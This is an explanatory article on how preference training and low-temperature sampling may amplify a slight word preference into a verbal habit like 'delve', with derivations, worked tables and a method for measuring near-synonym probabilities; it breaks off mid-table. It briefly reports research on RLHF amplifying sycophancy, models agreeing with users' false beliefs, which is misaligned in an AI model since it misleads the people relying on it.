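# How preference training and low-temperature sampling turn a slight word preference into a verbal habit

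## The explanation and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, use certain words far more often than human writers do. "Delve", "intricate" and "underscore" are the best-known English cases. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overuses and whose use in biomedical abstracts jumped between 2020 and 2024. They called the question of why a model favours these words over others "the puzzle of lexical overrepresentation". One proposed answer is that the preference was very small at first and something enlarged it.

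A *word slot* is a position in a text where several near-synonyms fit. In an abstract, for example, "This paper ___ the causes of X" could be completed with "explores", "examines", "investigates" or "delves into". A hundred human authors would use a mixture of these verbs, while a chat model may use the same one nearly every time.

According to this explanation, the habit starts with a slight preference for one verb, either in the model before its developers tune it or in the scores that guide the tuning. That preference is then amplified by preference training, which pushes the model towards highly scored text, by low-temperature sampling, which favours likely words when the model generates text, or by both. The model ends up choosing that verb over the alternatives almost every time, even though the text it learned from and the people who judged its answers favoured it at most slightly.

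In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) present a version of the explanation in which the slight preference comes from people. The evaluators who compare a model's answers prefer certain words, but so slightly that the role of this preference has gone unnoticed, and training on many such comparisons entrenches it. This account is appealing because it needs no strong cause. It is also easy to accept too quickly, since a slight preference for almost any word can be found by looking for it afterwards. The explanation is testable only if the size of the preference and how much it was amplified are measured, along with whether it favoured the word that the model came to overuse.

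### What counts as a verbal tic

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a critical review, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The review counts something as a tic only if it appears repeatedly across comparable contexts or recurs within a long conversation.

Frequent use alone does not show that a model has a verbal habit. Technical terms need repeating, explicit transitions can make an argument clearer, and reassurance may suit someone who has just described a personal difficulty. A word can also become common for reasons unrelated to language models. "Omicron" had one of the largest rises in Juzek and Ward's 2024 count of words in biomedical abstracts because of a virus variant. "Mash" rose tenfold with no obvious cause, but ChatGPT is not known to overuse it.

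For these reasons Wu and colleagues ask whether a suspect word is overrepresented against a matched baseline, meaning human text in the same genre, written for a similar purpose and audience, and whether it expresses a distinction that the passage needs. They use separate measures for the two questions, the share of responses that contain the word and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. If "explores" appears in 60 of 100 generated abstracts and annotators judge it unnecessary in 45 of those 60, the first measure is 60% and the second is 45% of all responses. Only the second bears directly on whether the word is a tic. Length also matters, because a longer answer gives every word more chances to appear.

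A word slot makes the second question easier, because if four verbs serve the sentence equally well, communicative need cannot explain why the model always picks one of them. But the slot leaves out one kind of overuse. A model may write "explores" too often because it produces too many sentences of the "this paper explores" type, even though it chooses among the verbs in an ordinary way.

### Models, training and sampling

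A language model works with *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The probability of an expression of several tokens, such as "delves into", is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place.

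Pretraining sets these probabilities. It runs the model on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given and treats an instruction as more text to continue.

Developers then usually add two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they continue next-token training on requests paired with good answers. In *preference training*, they train the model on comparisons in which people, or sometimes other AI systems, see several answers to the same request and mark which are better. A *tuned model* has been through one or both of these stages.

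Preference training has two common forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate network that estimates how much people would like an answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the reward is only implicit in the pattern of choices.

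Both forms include a penalty, weighted by β (beta), that keeps the tuned model close to a *reference model*, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. When β is small, even a minor difference in reward can shift the probabilities a long way. The *reward gap* between two verbs is the average difference in reward between answers that differ only in which of the two they use. How far preference training moves one verb past the other depends on the reward gap divided by β.

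Such gaps are probably small, since a rater judges a whole answer and few would choose between two abstracts because one has "explores" where the other has "examines". But Juzek and Ward conjectured in 2024 that hurried and badly paid evaluators may take certain words as a sign of quality, because checking words is quicker than checking content.

Temperature acts after all training is over. The model's raw output is a score for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Many services also sample from only the *k* most probable tokens (top-k)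 or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold (top-p, or nucleus sampling).

The *odds* of one word against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose that a base model gives "explores" a probability of 0.40 in the slot and "examines" 0.30. The odds are 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, and the log-odds are 0.29. Log-odds of zero mean that the two words are equally likely, and negative log-odds mean that the second is more likely. When the model chooses one of these two verbs, it chooses "explores" 57% of the time, which is a slight preference.

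Dividing the scores by a temperature divides the log-odds by the same number. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds double to 0.58, and "explores" is chosen 64 times in 100. For it to be chosen 99 times in 100, the log-odds must reach 4.6, sixteen times the starting value. Since the temperature only doubles them, training would have to multiply them by eight, and the explanation holds for this verb only if that is plausible.

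### Two questions about the winning word

Saying that tuning made a model repetitive can mean that tuning narrowed the choice, so that one word now holds most of the probability that several used to share. It can also mean that tuning changed which word is most likely. Either can happen without the other. The invented probabilities below show the possibilities for the slot in three models tuned from the same base.

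| | explores | examines | investigates | delves into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuned model B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Tuned model C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Models A and B have narrowed equally. A reader who saw only their output would find both monotonous and could not tell that A repeats the base model's favourite verb while B repeats one the base model rarely used. C has a new favourite but has not narrowed, because its four numbers are those of the base model in a different order.

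The lean in A is an *amplified preference*, which the base model already had and tuning enlarged. The lean in B is an *installed preference*, which tuning introduced where the base model had no lean or the opposite one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how models choose "random" numbers, makes the same distinction with the verbs "sharpen" and "install".

The distinction matters because sharpening, the simplest multiplier, cannot produce B. *Sharpening* means raising every probability to a power above 1 and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability from unlikely options to likely ones without changing their order. A low temperature does exactly this to the next token's probabilities. "Explores" therefore stays ahead of "delves into", whatever the power. If "delves into" overtakes it, something else must have favoured "delves into", and the candidates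 are a reward gap and the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

The reverse inference is weaker. A's winner was also the base model's favourite, but this does not prove that sharpening alone was responsible, since the reward may have favoured the same verb. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why tuned models lose diversity, annotators systematically favour familiar text. A base model tends to give familiar wording a high probability, so a reward with that bias would often favour wording the model already preferred.

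The two labels also leave out how far training has to shift a preference. If "examines" came to dominate the slot, the preference would count as installed because the base model leaned the other way, but a shift of only 0.29 in log-odds would make the word as likely as the one the base model preferred. *ECHO* (2026), a study of vocabulary collapse under preference training, reports much larger gaps. Its "well tokens" typically start 17 to 39 nats below the tokens the base model prefers. A nat is one unit of log-odds, so 17 nats correspond to odds of about 24 million to one against. With gaps that large, the preference for these tokens could not have grown from a slight lean in the base model.

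The slight preference need not come from the base model. The 2024 paper by Juzek and Ward lists several possible causes of a word's overuse. The word may be common in the pretraining text, in which case the model may only be reproducing the frequency it learned, without any amplification. It may also be common in the sample dialogues used for fine-tuning. The network's architecture or the algorithm that splits text into tokens might favour it, as might the request, if the model associates scientific prose with that vocabulary. The paper also lists human feedback and settings such as temperature. Juzek and Ward expect several of these causes to operate together. The slight-lean explanation also combines causes, since one produces the initial preference and another amplifies it.

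A reward can also favour a word strongly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a habit of mentioning goblins to training that had "unknowingly" given "particularly high rewards" to metaphors with creatures. The more strongly a reward favours a word, the less amplification is needed to make the word a habit.

### Judging the explanation for a given word

Someone who wants to know whether the explanation fits a particular word has to take these steps, in this order.

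1. Establish that the word is a verbal tic. Compare its frequency with human text of the same genre and purpose, and read a sample of its uses to see whether the passages needed it.
2. Collect slots in which the word appears and list the near-synonyms that would have fitted. If the model chooses normally within the slots and merely writes too many of them, the explanation does not apply.
3. Obtain the probability of each candidate in the same slots from the base model and from the tuned one, at temperature 1 and without truncation. Counts of generated text will not do on their own, because, as Ansari points out, they mix the model's own distribution with the effect of the sampling settings. This step requires access to both models' probabilities. For most commercial systems outsiders lack it, and the verdict has to stay provisional.
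4. Compare how widely the two models spread their probability. If the tuned model spreads it as widely as the base model did, training has not concentrated the choice, and the sampling settings become the main suspect.
5. Check whether the tuned model's leading word also led in the base model. This decides between an amplified and an installed preference.
6. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, work out how large a multiplication the change requires, and ask whether realistic values of the reward gap, β and the temperature could produce it.
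7. For an installed preference, search the fine-tuning examples and the reward for the source. A small reward gap would still fit the explanation, with the seed in the reward. A large one would mean that the lean was never slight.
8. Where possible, change the suspected cause, retrain or resample, and see whether the word's share of the slot falls. A comparison of two finished models shows that something between them changed the word's standing, but the developers will have altered many things at once.

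## How much training multiplies a slight preference

Preference training trades off reward against a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the reference model. A short calculation of where the two balance shows how much a given reward gap can change a word's probability.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write π₀(w) for the probability that the reference model gives to an answer w, π(w) for the tuned model's probability, and r(w) for the reward. For any one request, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

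Σ π(w)·r(w) − β·Σ π(w)·ln(π(w)/π₀(w))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the tuned model puts probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. This is the reverse form, which averages over the tuned model's answers.

Suppose that a tiny share ε of the probability moves from answer w₂ to answer w₁. The average reward changes by ε·(r(w₁) − r(w₂)), and the penalty changes by β·ε·[ln(π(w₁)/π₀(w₁)) − ln(π(w₂)/π₀(w₂))]. At the maximum no such move brings a gain, so the two changes must be equal. Rearranging gives

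ln(π(w₁)/π(w₂)) = ln(π₀(w₁)/π₀(w₂)) + (r(w₁) − r(w₂))/β

The same holds for every pair of answers, so π(w) is proportional to π₀(w)·exp(r(w)/β). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, gives this closed form and shows how DPO comes from solving it for the reward. The reward difference between two answers is β times the change in their log-odds.

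If the two answers are identical except that one has "explores" where the other has "examines", the equation describes the choice between those two words. Training raises the log-odds of "explores" over "examines" by the reward gap divided by β, regardless of the starting odds. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 when β is 1, by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

The reward usually gets its scale from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers w₁ to w₂ at 1/(1 + exp(−(r(w₁) − r(w₂)))). The reward gap is then the log-odds of the raters' choice, so a 51 to 49 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.04.

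*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from that same 51 to 49 split. Without any penalty, the optimal model gives the majority's answer every time, so 51 to 49 becomes 100 to 0. A KL penalty does not make the model match the raters either, because the tuned model keeps the reference model's own lean. In extreme cases that lean can still nearly eliminate a minority preference, which the paper calls "preference collapse". At β = 1 the optimum reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model has no lean of its own. If the raters prefer one answer 70 to 30 and the reference model already leans toward it by the same margin, the two log-odds add up and the tuned model gives that answer 84% of the time. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias arises even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly.

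Collecting more ratings does not help either. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) analyse the statistics of a different bias, the effect of stressful working conditions on raters' judgements, which they hypothesise but have not measured. Random differences between raters average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. A shared liking for a word would also remain, and more data would only make the estimate of it more precise. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) likewise note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that concentration caused by the training objective persists as preference data grow.

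*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that RLHF also greatly amplifies a slight skew in answer length already present in preference data.

### When raters favour familiar wording

The raters' taste may itself depend on how likely a text is. To allow for this, split the reward into two parts, r(w) = b(w) + α·ln π₀(w). The number α measures how much raters reward a text merely for being likely under the reference model, and b collects everything else they care about. Putting this reward into the optimum gives the formula on which the rest of the section relies:

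tuned log-odds = (1 + α/β) × reference log-odds + (gap in b)/β

If raters are otherwise indifferent between the words in a slot, the gap in b is zero and training sharpens the reference distribution by raising it to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 4, and a 57 to 43 preference becomes 76 to 24. Sharpening doesn't change the words' ranking, so a new preference has to come from the gap in b.

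The formula starts from the reference model, not the base model. If supervised fine-tuning had already made the reference model favour a word, comparing the base and tuned models would show a preference that the reward didn't cause.

*Verbalized Sampling* offers direct evidence that α is positive. The paper used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, to form 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. It computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more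 helpful. A regression on all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

A second test covered five smaller base models and four preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. GPT-4 rather than people had labelled one of the datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This result is harder to interpret because the test did not hold quality constant, so the models may have given higher probability to the preferred answers because they were better. The HelpSteer result has a milder version of this problem, since two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness.

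The regression also used the *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and this difference matters a great deal for single words. Suppose the reference model favours "explores" over "delves into" by four to one at one point in a 200-token answer. Choosing "explores" raises the answer's total log-probability by 1.39, its average by 0.007, and the predicted reward by 0.004. The correct α for the formula is therefore 0.57/200, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.03, whereas the raw coefficient would have given 6.7. An exponent of 4 would require a β of about 0.001.

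Raters may react to a familiar word more strongly than its small effect on an average suggests, but a regression on whole answers cannot show this. The HelpSteer data are evidence of a preference for typical answers, but not yet of a large sharpening exponent for the choice between two verbs.

### A slot with four verbs

The two parts of the formula have very different effects on a word that starts out rare. The table uses a new set of invented shares for the slot in "This paper ___ the causes of X". It gives the reference model's shares, then the shares after applying an exponent of 4 with no other reward, a reward term of 3 (the gap in b divided by β) for "delves into" with no sharpening, and both together.

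| | Reference model | Exponent 4 | Reward term 3 for "delves into" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explores | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| examines | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| investigates | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| delves into | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Sharpening with an exponent of 4 nearly removes "delves into", which falls from one use in ten to about one in 400. It does much less to separate the two most common words. "Explores" began only slightly ahead of "examines", which is still used more than a third of the time. The exponent would have to be about 34 for "explores" to be chosen over "examines" 99 times in 100.

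The reward term multiplies a word's odds by the same factor whatever its starting share. A term of 3 multiplies the odds by 20, which takes "delves into" from 10% to 69%. At β = 0.1, a term of 3 requires a reward gap of 0.3, equivalent to raters preferring the word 57% of the time, while at β = 0.02 it requires a gap of only 0.06, or 51.5% of the time.

When both operate, sharpening works against the rare word. The same reward term now gives "delves into" a share of only 5%, because the exponent first multiplies its deficit against "explores" by four. "Delves into" would need a reward term of about 6.8 to regain a share of 69%. A word that is rare in the reference model can therefore become a habit only if the reward favours it, and the stronger the raters' taste for familiar wording, the more the reward has to favour it.

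### Choosing the best of several drafts

A reward model can change what users read without any retraining. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n drafts, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. If the drafts are independent and the reward model always ranks a draft containing the word above a draft without it, the returned draft lacks the word only when all n drafts lack it. When each draft contains the word with probability p, the returned draft therefore contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A word that appears in 10% of drafts would appear in 34% of results with four drafts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen.

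*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this formula for any feature of an answer, and applies it to agreement with a user's false belief. The increase in the feature's share equals n times the covariance, across the drafts, between having the feature and the draft's reward quantile raised to the power n − 1. If every draft with the feature outranks every draft without it, the expression reduces to the formula above. If the reward ignores the feature, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10% however many drafts there are. Real rewards fall between these two cases, and a slight preference is much closer to the second.

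### A measured preference

In the 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward looked for both the words that became more frequent and the raters' preference for them. They took 10,000 abstracts published in 2020 from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and kept the 9,853 that had at least 40 words. They asked Llama 3.2-3B Base and its tuned version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, to continue each abstract from its first half. Meta's preference training for Llama 3 uses DPO. After GPT-4o removed commentary and repetitive loops, the base model's continuations came to 2.3 million words and the tuned model's to 2.2 million.

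The adjective "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of more than 8,000%. "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. All but one of them were also more frequent than in the real second halves of the abstracts, so the tuned model had moved away from human usage too. The 814 words included 28 of the 32 that earlier studies had named as typical of language models.

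Some entries have nothing to do with style. "Radar" rose 27-fold because several abstracts discussed radar, and the tuned model's continuations stayed on topic while the base model's did not.

For the rating experiment, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of abstracts that matched in content and length but differed in these words. They had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts of about 100 words from each set of keywords. They discarded texts outside 90 to 110 words. They also discarded texts containing any of the 21 overused words from their 2024 study, because readers had already begun to react against "delve". This left 8,710 texts. Each text's score was the sum of its words' percentage increases from base to tuned model, divided by 1,000. For 30 of the 50 topics, they paired a high-scoring text with a low-scoring one, with average scores of 7.2 and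 1.7.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 raters from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often recruit there. Each rater saw 20 of the pairs, along with control items, and said which abstract they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward dropped 187 participants who had failed attention checks, answered too fast or stopped early. Of the remaining 4,039 ratings, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the suspect words.

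### How small β would have to be

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference is a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. In a slot where the reference model uses two words equally often, the optimum gives the preferred word

- 52% of the uses at β = 1
- 72% at β = 0.1
- 99% at β = 0.02

With a small enough β, a preference that no individual rater would notice can make a word nearly certain to be chosen. The result is less extreme for a word that starts far behind. A word with a 1% share against a single rival has log-odds of −4.6, and even at β = 0.02 a gap of 0.096 raises its share only to 55%. With the same gap, the "well tokens" that *ECHO* found 17 to 39 nats below the base model's preferred tokens would need a β below 0.006 to become equally likely.

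Best-of-n selection amplifies the same preference far less. Suppose drafts' scores are normally distributed and a draft with the word outscores one without it 52.4% of the time. If half the drafts contain the word, the best of sixteen contains it about 54% of the time, and the best of a thousand only about 57%.

The calculation works backwards, from the increases in Llama's word frequencies to β. Multiplying a rare word's frequency by some factor raises its log-odds by roughly the natural logarithm of that factor. Dividing the gap of 0.096 by this rise in log-odds gives the β at which the optimum would produce that increase.

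| | Base, per million words | Tuned, per million words | Multiplied by | Rise in log-odds | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 | 4.4 | 0.022 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 | 3.9 | 0.025 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 33 | 3.5 | 0.027 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 32 | 3.5 | 0.028 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 | 3.4 | 0.028 |

The values range from roughly 0.02 to 0.03. At β = 0.1, the same gap would multiply a word's odds by only 2.6, leaving most of each increase unexplained.

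### Problems with the estimate

The closeness of those five values proves little, because they all come from the same gap of 0.096 and from increases that are similar on a logarithmic scale. The gap itself is uncertain. Juzek and Ward's significance test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although they come from 30 pairs and from raters who each judged up to 20 of them. A mixed-effects regression allows for this and gives the same 52.4%, with a z-value of 33. But that z-value compares the estimate with zero, and the relevant comparison is with an even split. The standard error it implies is about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The 95% range is about 49% to 56%, which corresponds to a gap between slightly below zero and 0.22. If the gap were 0.22, a β of 0.05 to 0.07 would be enough, but if it were negative, no β would work.

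The gap is also between whole texts that differed in many words, so it has to be divided among those words. Each use of "underscore" adds 2.8 to a text's score, so the average difference of 5.5 between paired texts equals about two uses. If two words shared the gap equally, each would account for 0.048, and the β needed would halve. Juzek and Ward add that sentence patterns typical of language models might accompany the suspect words and explain some of the preference.

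"Nuanced" is a more serious problem for the slight-preference explanation. When the high-scoring text contained the word, raters chose that text only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other pairs. If the word was responsible, its reward gap was about −0.14, and preference training should have made it rarer at any β. Instead, its use rose more than that of any other word. Juzek and Ward had not planned this analysis, and they suggest that the word may have stood out and put raters off, as "delve" does. Raters who worked on Llama's training data may have felt differently about it, but this experiment does not support the slight-preference explanation for "nuanced".

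Several of the increases are calculated from very few occurrences. A rate of 0.6 per million in 2.3 million words is one or two occurrences. If the base model's true rate for "nuanced" were five times as high, the increase in log-odds would fall from 4.4 to 2.8 and the β needed would rise to 0.034. The estimate for "underscore" is more reliable because the word occurs about ten times in the base model's text.

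The comparison also mixes causes. The counts cover all of a model's text, so they can't show whether the model chooses the word more often within slots or produces more slots. The step from Base to Instruct also includes instruction tuning, which Juzek and Ward think is an unlikely source of the overuse. The formula covers only the part of the increase that happened after the reference model was fixed. If the example answers used before that point already contained "nuanced" often, the rater preference accounts for less of the increase and β could be larger.

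The effect of a β of 0.02 depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. The values in the table are for rewards in Bradley–Terry units, where a gap of 0.096 means a 52.4% preference. A developer who rescales the rewards before training will need a different β to get the same result.

Actual training also stops short of the optimum or misses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, as an approximate optimiser of the penalised objective. According to Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI appears to stop training early to limit bias. If training stops early, word probabilities change less than the formula predicts, so an even smaller β is needed to explain a given increase. DPO can instead overshoot the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi point out that its objective enforces the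 KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, which makes overfitting easier.

Rewards attach to whole answers, and the slot formula is exact only for answers that are otherwise identical. For a feature such as "contains *nuanced*", Shapira and colleagues show that training multiplies the odds by the average of exp(r/β) over answers that have the feature, divided by the same average over answers that lack it. (Here β is the penalty weight; they use β for its inverse.) If the rewards in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the log-odds rise by the gap in average reward divided by β. If the spreads differ, the group with the wider spread also gains an advantage, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. If the standard deviations are 0.51 for answers with the word and 0.50 for the rest, the difference in spread adds 0.5 to the log-odds at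 β = 0.1. At β = 0.02 it adds 12.6, more than twice what the measured gap contributes. The lower the β that the explanation needs, the less the raters' average preference determines the outcome.

Pairs of answers that differ in only one respect avoid this problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses such pairs to test features other than single words. It exaggerates one feature of an answer, leaves the rest of the content unchanged, and has reward models and language-model judges choose between the two versions. The models and judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. In Bradley–Terry units, these preferences correspond to gaps of about 2.1 and 0.4. The smaller gap is four times the one Juzek and Ward's raters showed for a group of words. Running the same test on answers that differ in one verb would measure the reward gap for that verb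 directly.

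## Measuring how two models divide probability among near-synonyms

A model may use a word often because it prefers that word to its synonyms, or because it writes more sentences where the word would fit. Researchers can tell these apart by giving both models the same preceding text and computing the probability that each assigns to every verb that would fit next. This usually requires models with public weights.

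Counting generated words cannot replace measuring the probabilities directly, because the counts depend on the sampling temperature. If a tuned model writes "explores" 97 times and "examines" 3 times, its share for "explores" before temperature is applied would be 97% if the samples were drawn at a temperature of 1, but 85% at 0.5 and 74% at 0.3. Small samples also miss rare words. A verb with a 0.2% share is absent from 82% of samples of 100, and a count of zero gives no log-odds. The base model's share for a rare word is needed to tell whether tuning amplified an existing preference or created a new one.

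### Collecting slots and candidates

The measurement uses human-written passages from the genre where the habit appears. Passages in which the tuned model itself wrote "explores" over-represent the contexts that favour that verb, so they would make the preference look larger than it is. The search covers sentences containing any of the near-synonyms, not only the suspected one, and each passage is cut off just before the verb. A few sentences before the cut remain, because they establish the topic and genre.

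The next step is to decide, sentence by sentence, which verbs could replace the original without changing the meaning or the grammar. A thesaurus cannot do this, because words that are interchangeable in one sentence may not be in another. In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) had two language models and WordNet, a database of English synonyms, propose replacements for words in web text, and had a third model judge each proposal in its sentence. Over 25 occurrences of "safety", the judge accepted "protection" every time and "security" 22 times. It accepted "security" in a sentence about highway safety but rejected it in one about sun safety tips. The judge's answers varied between runs, so Zheng and Shani ran it three times and kept any word accepted at least once. The judge also accepted the misspelling "safeguat". In a study of a single slot, a person can check the list.

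The judge reads the whole sentence, but a model computes its probabilities only from the text before the slot. After "This paper", it may give most of the probability to "presents" or "proposes", neither of which fits before "the causes of X". Those verbs stay out of the set, so the more probability they get, the lower the set's total.

### Scoring each word

Ansari asked models for a random integer between 1 and N and computed the probability of every answer. For an integer n, the formula is

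P(n) = Σ over spellings v of n: [P(v₁) · P(v₂ | v₁) · …] · P(stop | v)

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the tokens of one spelling and every probability is also conditional on the prompt. The last term, the *stop factor*, is the probability that the model ends its answer right after the number. Without it, "1" and "17" would overlap, because a model can write "17" by first writing "1" and then "7". With it, each P(n) is the probability of one complete answer, and no two answers overlap.

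The answer continues after a verb in a slot, so for words the stop factor becomes the probability that the word ends there. This is the summed probability of all next tokens that begin a new word, plus punctuation and the end of the text. The correction is needed because many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach the space to the front of a word, so a token alone doesn't show whether the word has ended. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "mark" after "She saw the", where the token's probability includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "marker". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that word probabilities computed without the correction can add up to more than 1. It gives the example of "matron", which is split into "mat" and "ron",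 so its uncorrected probability can never exceed that of "mat", even in "I was a ___ in France", where "matron" fits better.

The full correction also divides by the probability that a new word begins at the slot, which is the same for every candidate and so cancels from the shares and the log-odds. When Pimentel and Meister reran two earlier linguistic analyses with corrected probabilities, the measured quantities changed significantly but the conclusions did not. The correction will be small for most verbs, but it matters when one candidate's tokens also begin a longer word. It also matters before a likely comma or full stop, so punctuation has to count as a word ending.

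The invented numbers below show the calculation for a base model after "This paper".

| | Token probabilities | Word ends | Product | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explores | 0.020 | 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.40 |
| examines | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.0149 | 0.30 |
| investig + ates | 0.025 × 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.0124 | 0.25 |
| del + ves + into | 0.003 × 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

The four products add up to 0.05, the *set total*. Dividing each product by this total gives the shares. Comparing only first tokens would have put "investigates" in the lead, although half of the probability of its first token, "investig", belongs to other words. Such splits are common. Llama's tokeniser splits 76.5% of the word occurrences in Zheng and Shani's collection, which gives rare words more weight than ordinary text does.

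Llama's tokeniser treats "safety" as one token after a space but as "s" and "afety" without one. Ansari scored both forms of every number and added their probabilities, because which form is more probable depends on where the prompt ends, and the output doesn't show when one is missing. In running prose, the context should end before the space, and the scored form should include it. The form without a space would run into the previous word ("paperexplores"), so it should be added only where it also produces the word, such as at the start of an answer or after an opening quotation mark.

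A model can also spell a word in non-standard ways, for example as "expl" and "ores" when "explores" is a single token. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give every such spelling some probability, though typically little. The probability computed from the standard spelling alone is therefore a lower bound, but it seems to be a close one. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that it comes very close to a text's full probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that ignoring non-standard spellings changes the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more in data with long, complex words. For a word with a probability of 0.01, a 0.5% error in log-likelihood would change the log-odds by about 0.02.

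The set's total probability should appear next to the shares. Ansari excluded results with a total below 0.10, reasoning that they described only a small minority of what the model writes. That cutoff suits prompts that ask for only a number. In prose, a total of 0.05 after "This paper" is normal because dozens of verbs can follow, so it is more useful to check whether the two models' totals are similar.

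A programming mistake in these steps can produce plausible numbers, so it is worth comparing some of them with real output. Ansari drew 5,000 samples from one small model at a temperature of 0.7. The computed total was 0.150 and the sampled total was 0.144. The most likely integer had a computed share of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. Ansari recommends at least one such check per model but did only this one.

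### The slope and the shift

A researcher can score the same contexts with both models at a temperature of 1, without truncation, and compute the log-odds of each verb against a reference verb, here "examines", in every slot. The total probability of the set cancels out of these log-odds. Under the formula from the previous section, the tuned log-odds are a straight-line function of the base log-odds, with a slope of 1 + α/β and a constant set by the gap in b. Plotting one against the other over many slots tests the formula.

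If tuning had changed nothing, the points would lie on a line of slope 1 through the origin. A slope above 1 means tuning amplified the base model's lean in each slot, in either direction. The *shift* is the height of the line where the base log-odds are zero. A positive shift is an installed preference, which adds the same amount to a verb's log-odds in every slot, even where the base model had no lean.

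These invented log-odds against "examines" come from five slots.

| Slot | explores, base | explores, tuned | delves into, base | delves into, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.3 |
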